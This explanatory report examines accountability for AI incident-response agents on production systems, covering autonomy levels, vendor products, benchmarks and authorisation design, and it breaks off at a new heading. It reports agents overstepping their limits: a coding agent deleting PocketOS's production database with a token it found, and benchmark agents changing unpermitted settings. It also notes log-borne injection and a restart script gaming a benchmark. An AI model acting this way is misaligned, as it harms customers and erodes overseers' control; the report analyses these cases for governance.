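# Accountability and escalation for AI agents that act on production systems without waiting for human approval

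## What the agents do, and why they act before anyone approves

An incident-response agent is software, built around a large language model, that helps keep online services running. It receives alerts from a production system (the live system that customers use), searches logs and measurements for the cause of a fault, and proposes a remedy. Some agents also carry out the remedy, such as restarting a program, shifting traffic to another data centre, rolling a release back to the previous version, or failing over a database (switching to its standby copy). This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago. It has traditionally fallen to an on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer the pager.

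Companies want such agents because they are quick and available at any hour. But mistakes on a live system are expensive, and when no person approved the change, it is unclear who should answer for it. After Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its agent for general use, InfoQ (2026) reported that many developers in a popular Reddit thread were questioning its lack of an accountability model. How serious that gap is depends on which steps of an incident the agent performs and whether a person reviews its conclusion before the change is made.

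### One incident, from alert to recovery

In a hypothetical case, a company's checkout service fails at 03:10 while the on-call engineer is asleep. The company loses $500 for every minute that customers cannot pay. Once the pager goes off, the engineer needs 25 minutes to wake, log in, work out what is wrong and act, while an agent needs 2 minutes. One fix available to the agent is a database failover, but a wrong failover costs the company $400,000, including what it owes its merchants.

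*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, divides the handling of an incident into six stages. In the checkout case, detection takes seconds. A monitoring program registers that payments are failing and raises an alert. Triage means grouping the related alerts into one incident, judging its severity and routing it to the team that owns checkout. Localisation ranks the possible causes (the payment program, its database, last night's release), and diagnosis explains how one of them produced the failure. Mitigation is the change that restores payments. Afterwards, in the learning stage, the team uses the outcome to add a monitor or a test, or to improve a runbook, which is a written procedure for a known fault.

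Software has long handled detection. Language models are now also used for triage, localisation and diagnosis, which engineers used to do by searching through dashboards. Mitigation is harder to hand over because someone has to decide whether a change should go ahead, and someone has to make it. An agent can make the change and leave the decision to an engineer, or it can do both, in which case a live system changes without anyone having approved that particular change.

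A mitigating action doesn't have to repair the fault. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release never clears its cache. Memory fills up, payments slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra traffic makes the delay worse. A restart reduces the delay for a while but leaves the fault in place. A rollback removes the cause, but the service hasn't recovered until its backlog is also back to normal. At 03:10 the restart may still be the sensible choice, since it stops the loss until people can look for the cause during the day. Autonomy is plausible largely because an agent can pick a helpful change from a short list without fully understanding the bug, though it can also pick the wrong one.

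With the invented figures, waiting for the engineer costs 25 × $500, or $12,500. An agent that acts correctly after 2 minutes holds the loss to $1,000, saving $11,500. One wrong failover costs about as much as 35 correct ones save, so the agent must be wrong less than about once in 35 attempts for acting alone to save money on average. This calculation assumes that a newly woken engineer never makes the same mistake, an assumption that favors waiting. If a mistaken restart adds only a few minutes of outage, restarting without approval can save money even when the agent is wrong much more often, so the case for skipping approval has to be made separately for each action.

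### Google's autonomy levels

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the tools that Google runs on its own systems and gives the most detailed public scale of agent autonomy. The scale sorts agents into levels based on how many steps the software performs and how many are left to people.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigating | Approving | Executing | Directing a multi-step response |
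|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L0 an engineer does everything after the alert. At L1 the software investigates and suggests a likely cause, and the engineer decides what to do and does it by hand. At L2 (review mode) the agent can make the change itself once a person has approved the plan. At L3 (autonomous mode) the agent detects, decides and acts without approval within specific, well-defined scenarios, and people often learn of it from a notification. At L4 the agent tries one mitigation, watches the effect, tries another or reverses the first, and continues until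 the service is stable, including in incidents that no simple playbook covers.

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for accountability. In the checkout case, an L2 agent has its plan ready at 03:12 and then waits for an engineer who is not yet at her laptop. The agent has saved her the investigation, but the company keeps losing $500 a minute until she reads and approves the plan. An L3 agent would already have acted. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the step to L3 critical and demand substantially stronger proof of reliability for it than for the earlier steps. In their view, a well-tested agent eventually stops needing approval, at least for routine work. They treat L2 as either a short-lived stage in which people learn to trust the safety checks or a fallback for when one of those checks fails.

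Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first responder to production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a cause and selects a mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept the suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts without approval. Its requests pass through a separate control plane, software that checks each one against fixed rules before carrying it out. After acting, the agent waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to a person.

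Google's rule applies "critical" to operations and "minor" to incidents, so it is unclear whether a harmless restart during a serious outage needs approval. The boundary with L4 is also unclear, because a second attempt after a failed first one looks much like the behaviour that the scale reserves for that level. At the checkout company, a database failover during a payment outage would almost certainly count as critical, so an agent following the rule would wait for approval in the kind of incident where delay does the most harm.

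Saving time is only part of Google's reason for wanting L3. Its engineers now write code with AI assistance, and the company is planning for up to four times the present rate of development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that operations must become more autonomous if their cost is to hold steady under that load. They add that frequent changes make rollbacks less safe, because when dozens of changes have followed a faulty release, rolling back may also remove security patches that arrived in between. They also acknowledge that an agent's mistake can spread faster than a human operator's and have a far larger blast radius, meaning that it affects more of the system and more customers.

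The 2 minutes in the invented case are, if anything, optimistic. Google gives AI Alert, its alert-enrichment tool that cannot make changes, about 2 minutes just to collect the relevant facts and suggest possible causes.

### Products that propose and products that execute

Outside Google, products called "agents" have very different powers. Some only investigate and recommend. According to Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions*, the specialist vendor's product proposes steps such as silencing a noisy alert or reverting a suspect code change, but a person must explicitly approve every action, and the product has no direct access to the functions that would change a customer's monitoring platforms.

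Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can carry out actions itself, but it starts with read-only access, and the customer must grant it write permission by assigning it roles. Microsoft sums up the resulting workflow as "Ask agent, approve, done". This replaces having an engineer click through the management portal to find the right resource. According to Microsoft's product site, some limits remain even with write permission. For instance, the agent cannot run commands on the store that holds passwords and keys, or change any resource that an administrator has locked as read-only.

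When AWS released AWS DevOps Agent for general use on 31 March 2026, AWS (2026) already advertised it as a teammate that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents". The agent could then only investigate and recommend, and people had to resolve the incidents themselves. AWS added the ability to change customers' systems on 25 August. AWS's *What's new* calls these changes "directed actions", operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform, and those that create or modify resources are off by default. When the agent reaches such a step, it pauses until someone approves or rejects it, according to AWS's technical reference page *ApprovalAction*.

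An engineer's trial three days after that release shows how limited the agent's new ability to make changes was. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) first deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and drew up a plan but could not carry it out, because restoring such a rule was not among the actions AWS supports. In a second trial, where a network route was missing, the agent requested approval and Takayama gave it. The route was restored and the application recovered. AWS's rules also bar the agent from deleting resources such as servers or databases, even with the operator's approval.

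MarketBeat reported that AWS introduced the product's successor, AWS Ops Agent, as generally available at its annual conference, re:Invent 2026. The new agent does more than its predecessor, including reviewing code changes before release. The current product page still tells customers that they define which actions the agent may take and "approve actions before they run", which places it at L2 on Google's scale as of December 2026. AWS has also published a design for permanent repairs, which take longer. A finished mitigation plan goes automatically to a coding agent that prepares the fix, and the only human step is approving the proposed code.

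So an AWS customer with the invented company's problem would have a diagnosis waiting when the engineer opened her laptop, but the outage would continue until she approved the fix. Neither Microsoft's nor AWS's agent can change anything until the customer grants permission or turns the feature on.

### The evidence for letting agents act

The survey by Zhao and colleagues is useful here because it focuses on what each system did in tests rather than what its designers hope it will do. They searched the main computing libraries, conference proceedings and preprints up to August 2026. They kept work that described a method or an industrial system in enough detail and reported an evaluation or a relevant design, and excluded claims based only on marketing. From this literature, they audited 22 systems that use language models and graded the strongest evidence for each.

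The evidence grades run from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested proposal. E1 is a benchmark, often with faults that researchers injected. E2 replays real past incidents, which is more realistic but still has the benefit of hindsight. E3 covers user studies and real deployments, which show that people use a system. Only E4, a planned comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects, can show that the system improves outcomes.

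Fourteen of the 22 systems are copilots, which give advice on material they receive. Six are read-only investigators, which choose for themselves what to look at and change nothing. Two have write authority, meaning that they can alter the system they look after. (Zhao and colleagues also number their levels from L0 to L4, but the numbers do not match Google's: a system that takes pre-approved actions on its own is L4 in the survey and L3 at Google.)

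The two are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, executes the actions that its tools support and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, with no analysis of how it would reverse a mistake. STRATUS has an explicit method for undoing its own changes. It comes with a guarantee that it will not leave the system worse than it found it, under assumptions including that nothing else is changing the system at the same time and that every undo works faithfully. Researchers have tested STRATUS on interactive benchmarks but not in production, and neither system has E4 evidence.

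None of the audited systems falls between investigators and autonomous actors, the category in which an agent executes a change that a person has just approved. AWS sells this arrangement and Microsoft describes it, so the research literature offers little direct help to a company deciding whether to buy it. AI Operator is also not among the 22 audited systems. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result anywhere, for Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures in cloud computing and chooses preventive actions from a small fixed set, and its developers measured the outcome in production over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues think the evidence is strong because the set of actions is so narrow. Evidence thins as agents gain authority, and they suggest this is because measuring how often an agent's actions do harm requires letting it act on a live system.

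Vendors report much better results. In its March announcement, AWS cited up to 75% lower mean time to resolution (the average time from the start of an incident to its end), 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. These figures come from customers and partners who used the preview version, and "up to" refers to the best result rather than the typical one. AWS did not say in the announcement which incidents the 94% covers or who judged the answers.

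Each customer story gives the actual time and a guess at how long the work would have taken without the agent. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, resolved one disruption in 28 minutes against "an estimated two hours". Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, finished an investigation in 20 to 30 minutes and estimated that it would have taken one to two hours manually. AWS has published two versions of the Zenchef story with different causes. In the March version, the cause was a misconfigured access permission on a server, while on the current product page it is a coding error that mishandled an unfamiliar database value. The durations and most of the customer's quotation are the same in both. AWS may have corrected an early mistake, but the discrepancy makes the story weaker evidence that the agent identifies causes accurately.

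More importantly for the question of approval, all these results come from a period before August 2026 when the agent could not yet change anything. They are evidence that faster diagnosis helps people, but not of what happens when an agent acts.

Google's published figures have the same limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10% in an A/B test, in which only some incidents get the tool. For a second tool, which assembles the relevant charts, they report a cut of about 44% on the incidents it supports, but they don't describe the method. Both tools are at L1. The 10% figure is the most trustworthy of these numbers and also the smallest. In the invented case, a 10% cut would save the engineer two and a half minutes, or $1,250, while an agent acting on its own would save $11,500 if it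 acted correctly. That difference explains the appeal of L3 better than any vendor's percentage. AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, and Google keeps a record of every run, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish neither a recovery time nor an error rate for it.

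## Who authorises the agent, and for which actions

In review mode, an engineer looks at the evidence and approves a single action. In autonomous mode, someone approves a type of action in advance, and software determines whether each case belongs to that type. If an agent restarts the checkout program during an outage without asking, a person will normally have approved the restart weeks earlier, without knowing about that outage.

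Approving a type of action is harder than approving a single action. An engineer looking at one proposed restart only has to decide whether it makes sense now. Someone who approves restarts in general has to predict how often the agent will restart something wrongly over the coming months and how much damage that will do. She needs a record of the agent's past performance, and she has to define the type narrowly enough for that record to apply. She also needs to write the permission down, because she may not be available to explain it when the agent acts.

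### What the authorisation has to contain

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, proposes an "operational assurance contract" for each autonomy level. The contract lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must gather before acting, the checks it cannot bypass and a limit on how much it may do. It also covers how the agent must introduce and reverse changes, and what records it must leave. Permission to draft a change is separate from permission to apply it. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as their own synthesis, not as a tested method.

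A company has to add to the contract the name of the person who approved it, the date it expires and the events that suspend it. If the name is missing, there is nobody to question about the approval. A permission with no expiry date can remain in force after the system it was written for no longer exists.

Vague instructions can lead an agent to exceed its authority. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents given underspecified instructions for operations work overstepped a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. The test didn't use incident-response agents, but either kind would have to guess which actions an instruction such as "keep checkout healthy" allows.

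For the invented checkout service, an authorisation might read as follows.

| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Actions | Restart the checkout program. Roll back its latest release if that release is under 24 hours old and nothing else has shipped since. Every other action needs a person's approval, including any database failover. |
| Systems | The checkout program in production. Not the payment database, the store of card details or the fraud checks. |
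| Conditions | Fewer than 90% of payments have succeeded for three minutes, an incident is open, and no engineer or other agent is changing checkout. |
| Limits | One restart and one rollback per incident, at least five minutes apart, with no more than a quarter of the program's copies restarting at once. |
| Approver | The head of payments engineering, by name, with the security officer's written agreement. |
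| Expiry | 90 days after signature, or sooner if the agent's model, its instructions or the design of checkout changes. |
| Suspension | Any action outside this list, any action after which payments fall further, two failed actions in a month, or a loss of monitoring data. Only the approver can lift a suspension. |

The conditions are numbers and facts that ordinary monitoring software can check. If the condition were "when checkout is seriously degraded", the extent of the agent's permission would depend on its own model's judgement. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that diverting traffic away from one group of machines may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk during a regional peak, so a real authorisation would probably add a rule for sale days.

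Under this document, the company has to wait for its engineer on a night when the database is the cause, and it loses $12,500 as a result. It accepts that loss because it doesn't yet know how often the agent would get a $400,000 decision wrong.

### Who should sign

Several people could plausibly approve such a document, and each is missing something.

| Candidate | Knows best | Can answer for | Weak point |
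|---|---|---|---|
| Service owner | How checkout fails and what a restart or rollback might break | The reliability of checkout | May overlook harm to other teams' systems |
| Platform team | How the agent and its controls work across the company | The agent's configuration | Would be approving its own product |
| Security or risk officer | Access rights, audit duties and the worst plausible loss | Whether the company followed its own rules | Seldom knows whether a particular rollback is safe |
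| Change board | Which changes elsewhere might collide with this one | The quality of the review | Spreads responsibility over people who mostly don't know the service |
| Senior management | What loss the company can bear | The loss itself, including money owed to merchants | Relies on others for the technical facts |

The service owner is the best default choice to authorise the agent's actions. She knows the most about the service, and she has to answer both for an outage that runs too long and for a fix that makes it worse. A security officer answers mainly for harmful fixes, and so has little reason to allow any autonomy. The platform team is biased towards allowing autonomy because it wants people to use the agent it built.

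One person's signature should not be enough to authorise every action. If an action could damage other people's systems, those people need to agree as well. For example, shifting checkout traffic to a second data centre puts load on machines that other services share, so the platform team and the owners of those services also need to agree.

If an action cannot be undone, that is a separate reason for someone more senior to authorise it. A failover may affect only one service, but if the standby copy is a few seconds behind, the last payments may be lost for good. A company's spending rules offer a rough test. If the head of payments engineering could not approve a $400,000 purchase on her own, she should not be able to give an agent standing permission to take actions that could lose that much in one night. Someone who can approve that amount should decide, after hearing from the service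 owner and the database team. In some sectors of the European Union's economy, senior managers also have their own duties in this area under DORA and NIS2, the laws on digital resilience in finance and on cybersecurity.

An agent can use a standing permission repeatedly, so the approver should consider the total loss possible before the permission expires as well as the loss from one mistake. The limits on actions per incident and the rule that suspends the agent after two failures are meant to cap that total. Some actions, such as deleting a database, probably shouldn't be on the list of permitted actions, no matter who approves them.

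### Standard and emergency changes

Companies gave standing approvals long before they had agents. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three kinds. A standard change is low-risk, well understood and fully documented, and the company approves that type of change once. The company assesses and approves each normal change individually. An emergency change, such as an urgent repair during an outage, goes through a faster version of the same process, often with a smaller group or a single manager deciding.

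A checkout restart under the draft conditions fits the first definition fairly well. But a standard change usually covers what an engineer does after she has decided the procedure is needed, and an agent makes that decision too. A restart that is low-risk when a competent engineer picks the moment may be riskier when a model does. The approved change type therefore has to include the trigger as well as the procedure.

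A database failover isn't a standard change, because a mistake could do too much damage. Even if it is treated as an emergency change because payments are failing and every minute costs $500, ITIL still requires a person or group to authorise it, though more quickly. Some companies let the paperwork follow later, but if the agent fails over the database on its own at 03:12, that paperwork would only record that nobody had authorised the change. A manager could approve emergency failovers in advance, but that would be a standing authorisation and should have to meet the same tests.

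### Controls that auditors check

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to checkout because the service handles card payments. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1, a company's procedures for changing any system component in production must include the reason for the change, a description of it, its security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. The requirement does not specify whether one approval may cover a type of change. Reading it to allow a standing authorisation is reasonable, but the company should agree this with its assessor before the agent goes live. Each restart would then need its own record, citing the authorisation and giving the reason for acting that night.

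SOC 2 is more flexible. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, the company should authorise, test, approve and document changes to its infrastructure and software, and the accompanying guidance mentions a process for emergencies. The company can describe a standing approval as one of its controls, and the auditor then tests whether the agent stayed within it.

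If the company is listed in the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. Auditors examine who can change the programs that feed the accounts, and a bad change to checkout could cause the company to misstate revenue. The Act contains no rules on restarts or rollbacks.

Auditors working under any of these frameworks look for separation of duties, meaning the person who makes a change is not the one who approves it. At L3, software does both. The company can restore some separation by barring the people who configure the agent from signing its authorisation, and by enforcing the agent's limits in a control plane that it cannot alter.

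The agent's instructions are easy to overlook when deciding who can authorise its actions. According to Microsoft's *Step 4*, a setup guide for Azure SRE Agent, the agent builds its plan for an incident from the runbook the customer uploaded. An engineer who can edit that runbook without anyone else's approval may be able to cause a production change she isn't authorised to make herself. Runbook edits therefore need a second person's approval, as code edits usually do.

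### How an agent earns a wider scope

Google promotes its agents one type of action at a time, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call progressive authorisation. An agent starts at L2 and moves to L3 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios. It must first have a sustained and statistically significant record of success against "Golden" data, which consists of past incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right answer.

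Google collects these answers as part of normal work. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a structured description of what she did, and she accepts, corrects or rejects it. Every night Google tests its agents on recent incidents. An agent that gives "roll back" as the final action gets no credit unless it also names the exact program and version. Google also uses software-generated labels, but it checks their reliability against the Golden set because wrong labels would make an agent's measured accuracy unreliable.

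This is a sensible way to build a record, but it has weaknesses. A tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, and a match with what a person did in a past incident is not evidence of what the agent's action would do to a live system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also don't publish the success rate or number of cases that Google requires. Promotion can be reversed, though. The control plane can send an L3 request back to a person when the risk looks unusually high, and engineers can revoke L3 for every agent at once.

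A company that wants to set its own threshold can start from a simple calculation. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is *p* and its test runs are independent, so that the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

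The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, so the company can claim a failure rate under 1%. One failure in those 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need roughly 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

The checkout company breaks even on failovers if the agent makes one mistake in about 35 attempts, a failure rate of about 2.8%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the agent is below that rate takes around 107 failovers without a mistake. At two failovers a month, collecting them from real incidents would take almost four and a half years. Restarts need far less evidence. If a mistaken restart adds five minutes of outage, or $2,500, and a correct one saves $11,500, the agent could be wrong four times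 in five and still save money overall, assuming that the restart does no other harm.

The calculation also needs a count of failures, which vendors rarely advertise. Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 agents across its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. The incident figure counts only successes, so it can't support the bound of below 0.01% that 35,000 independent attempts with no failures would give. For the same reason, a company testing its agent in review mode must count a bad proposal as a failure even if the engineer rejected it in time.

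### Why 300 clean runs may prove much less

Real incidents are rarely independent. A company that needs 300 runs quickly will probably replay a few known faults many times, such as 20 faults 15 times each. If the agent gets the same result every time it sees a given fault, the company has 20 pieces of evidence instead of 300, and the bound is 3/20, or 15%. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of repeats per fault and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 38 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 8%. Fu and colleagues' benchmark has the same problem, with 3,000 trials but only 20 tasks, and they sensibly calculate their margins of error by resampling the tasks.

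Incidents also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a running application while about 60 faults occurred within an hour. Around six faults were active at a time, deliberately more than in a typical hour of production. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault, so an agent that misreads one fault is likely to misread another. Full credit required grouping a fault's alerts, finding its cause and repairing it while it was still active. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished the repair in time.

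New kinds of failure are probably the most serious problem, because old cases don't cover them, however many there are. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on live systems with injected faults. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both diagnosed and fixed 60.8% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with failure types new to the benchmark, such as disk errors and overloads that persist after their trigger is gone. STRATUS, one of the two agents with write authority in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. These tests used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even so, an agent's clean record on past incidents can't be assumed to carry over to an unfamiliar one.

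The agent also changes when a vendor updates the underlying model or the company rewrites a runbook. The old runs then no longer show how the current agent behaves, so the draft authorisation expires after either change.

### What on-call benchmarks add

The checkout company cannot predict from public benchmarks how often its agent will fail, but they do indicate which permissions deserve caution. Scores have risen quickly. Agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025). On SREGym in 2026, success at mitigation ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model.

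The tests differ too much for these numbers to form a trend, and some are easy to pass for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues note that a script that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems by clearing the alert without removing the defect. That might be acceptable to a company that only wants payments working until morning, provided the service stays up.

After the agent finishes, the Incident-Arena benchmark keeps customer traffic running, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks for damage to data and changes outside the permitted scope. Fu and colleagues used it to test ten combinations of model and software, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *InfraBench*, based on 12 infrastructure tasks, that immediate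 recovery is an incomplete measure of whether an agent can run a system.

In 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. The agents had only brief instructions and could not see the checks, which is another reason for an authorisation to spell out its scope. In 672 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the correct fix and still failed. About half of those agents stopped before the service had recovered, and most of the others failed a safety check, often because they kept changing things after the fix. Agents that left the system alone after a full fix passed 70% of the time, against 53% for those that made further changes. Harder cases may explain some of that gap, but it still supports a low limit on actions per incident.

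An agent can diagnose an outage correctly and still choose the wrong action. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. On SREGym, agents fixed between 22% and 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, sometimes by recognising a familiar symptom or by trying again. A vendor's figure for diagnostic accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the agent should be allowed to act.

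Many benchmarks measure only diagnosis. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives a model a snapshot of a broken system and scores how well it identifies the root causes. A model that misses one gets no credit. The best score at the benchmark's launch in May 2026 was 47%. ORCA-bench, which Fu and colleagues summarise, includes 195 cases in which nothing is wrong, and 40% of its weakest model's reports contain a made-up, implausible root cause. An engineer reading such a report wastes some time, but an L3 agent might try to repair a healthy system.

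The most relevant comparison for the checkout company is DBA-Bench, which tests repairs on live databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. This gap is a strong reason to keep database failover off the first list.

Fu and colleagues chose tasks to expose the weaknesses of the strongest models. Most routine restarts are much easier, so the results don't mean that an agent would fail a third of them. A company has to measure the failure rate for restarts on its own service.

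### Azure's default setting

A company using Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can authorise autonomous action by leaving a default setting unchanged. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in review mode, which Microsoft recommends for production incidents. But customers also create incident response plans, which determine which incidents the agent handles and whether it must ask before acting. Each plan has its own mode setting, which defaults to autonomous. The setup guide confirmed this in November 2026, with an instruction to select review and the note "Autonomous is the default." The agent's overall review setting applies only where a plan has no mode of its own.

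This is a change from Microsoft's earlier statement to customers that, by default, the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval.

Microsoft's advice is also inconsistent. Its guidance on response plans recommends autonomous mode for the most severe outages and review for lower-severity alerts. In its example, the agent acts alone on top-priority incidents in a primary database but asks first about incidents in an API. The checkout company's draft does the reverse. Microsoft presumably reasons that delay does the most harm in a severe outage. That is true, but severity measures only the harm of waiting, and in a database outage a wrong action can also do great harm.

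The agent still needs write permission, which limits the effect of the default. Microsoft states that without that permission, the agent asks a user for temporary access even in autonomous mode. The risk arises when one person grants write access, expecting every action to need approval, and a colleague later creates a plan without changing the default.

Approving an action and setting up a response plan can require different roles. Only an SRE Agent Administrator can approve a proposed action, whereas setting up a response plan requires the Contributor or Owner role on the agent, according to Microsoft's tutorial. If a company gives these roles to different people, someone who isn't allowed to approve a restart might still be able to set up a plan that lets the agent perform restarts without approval. Microsoft guards against this in one case. A standard user who creates a scheduled task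 through the API cannot give it more autonomy than the agent's overall setting allows.

Users have to click an information icon to read the dialog that explains the boundaries of autonomous mode, the customer's responsibilities and the liability terms. Microsoft warns that connecting an incident system for the first time can automatically create a "quickstart" plan, which may then handle the same incidents as the customer's own plans, and advises deleting it. A company with a written authorisation should therefore compare it with every active plan, including any created automatically.

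Microsoft suggests watching an agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then switching it to autonomous mode for the types of incident where people always approve its proposals. If the checkout company saw ten proposals a week and approved them all, it would have 20 to 40 clean runs. At best, if the runs were independent, 20 would put the failure rate below 15% and 40 would put it below 7.5%. That would be ample for restarts, where a mistake costs $2,500, but well short of the 107 runs needed to break even on failovers, where a mistake costs $400,000.

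## How identity, permissions and checks keep the agent within its authorisation

A written authorisation limits an agent only if the agent's credentials and the software around it enforce the limit. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and fleet management software for car rental firms, had written rules for its AI coding agent but little to enforce them. On 24 April 2026 the agent, which was supposed to be working on a test system, deleted the company's production database. Incident-response agents use the same kinds of credentials and cloud services, so they could do similar damage.

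### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging (the test copy of PocketOS's system), it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

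To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has access. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

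The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives a 30-hour outage in a summary marked as AI-generated. That is probably a misreading. Crane says that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a developer relations engineer at Railway, explained in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

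### Which controls were missing

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project, but neither stopped the request. One rule that the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive "git commands", which act on a store of source code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the model would have had to infer that the rule's purpose covered it.

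The agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can produce an apology because the user seems to want one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

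Railway accepted part of the criticism. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API endpoint that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that endpoint.

Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively unrestricted. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, such as staging, and that Crane's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens steered users towards it. Both have a point. Crane needed a token limited to certain operations, and the narrower tokens limit only the project or environment. A token for managing the domains of a live service has to work in production, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the database.

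PocketOS was itself at fault for leaving the token in a file that the agent could read and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". This made no difference to what the agent could do, because Railway's API gave the permission to anyone who held the token. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the security vendor Keeper Security, called the deletion an access control failure. His company sells access controls, but the facts support him, because a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

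### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a vendor gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". AWS gives a technical reason in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A language model makes unpredictable decisions and can't reliably distinguish commands from data because it processes both as text. Someone who can get a sentence into a log file may therefore be able to influence an agent that reads the log. AWS advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

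Withholding a permission prevents an action, unless the agent can find another credential, whereas an instruction only makes the action less likely. In the invented checkout company, the agent's authorisation excludes the payment database. If that exclusion appears only in the agent's prompt, the agent can still start a $400,000 failover. To enforce it, the company has to give the agent an identity without access to the database.

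Credentials alone can't enforce the rest of the document. The agent may restart checkout only when the payment success rate has been below 90% for three minutes, but an ordinary credential would also let it restart checkout at 99%. Another program has to check that the document's conditions are met each time the agent asks to act.

### One request through Google's control plane

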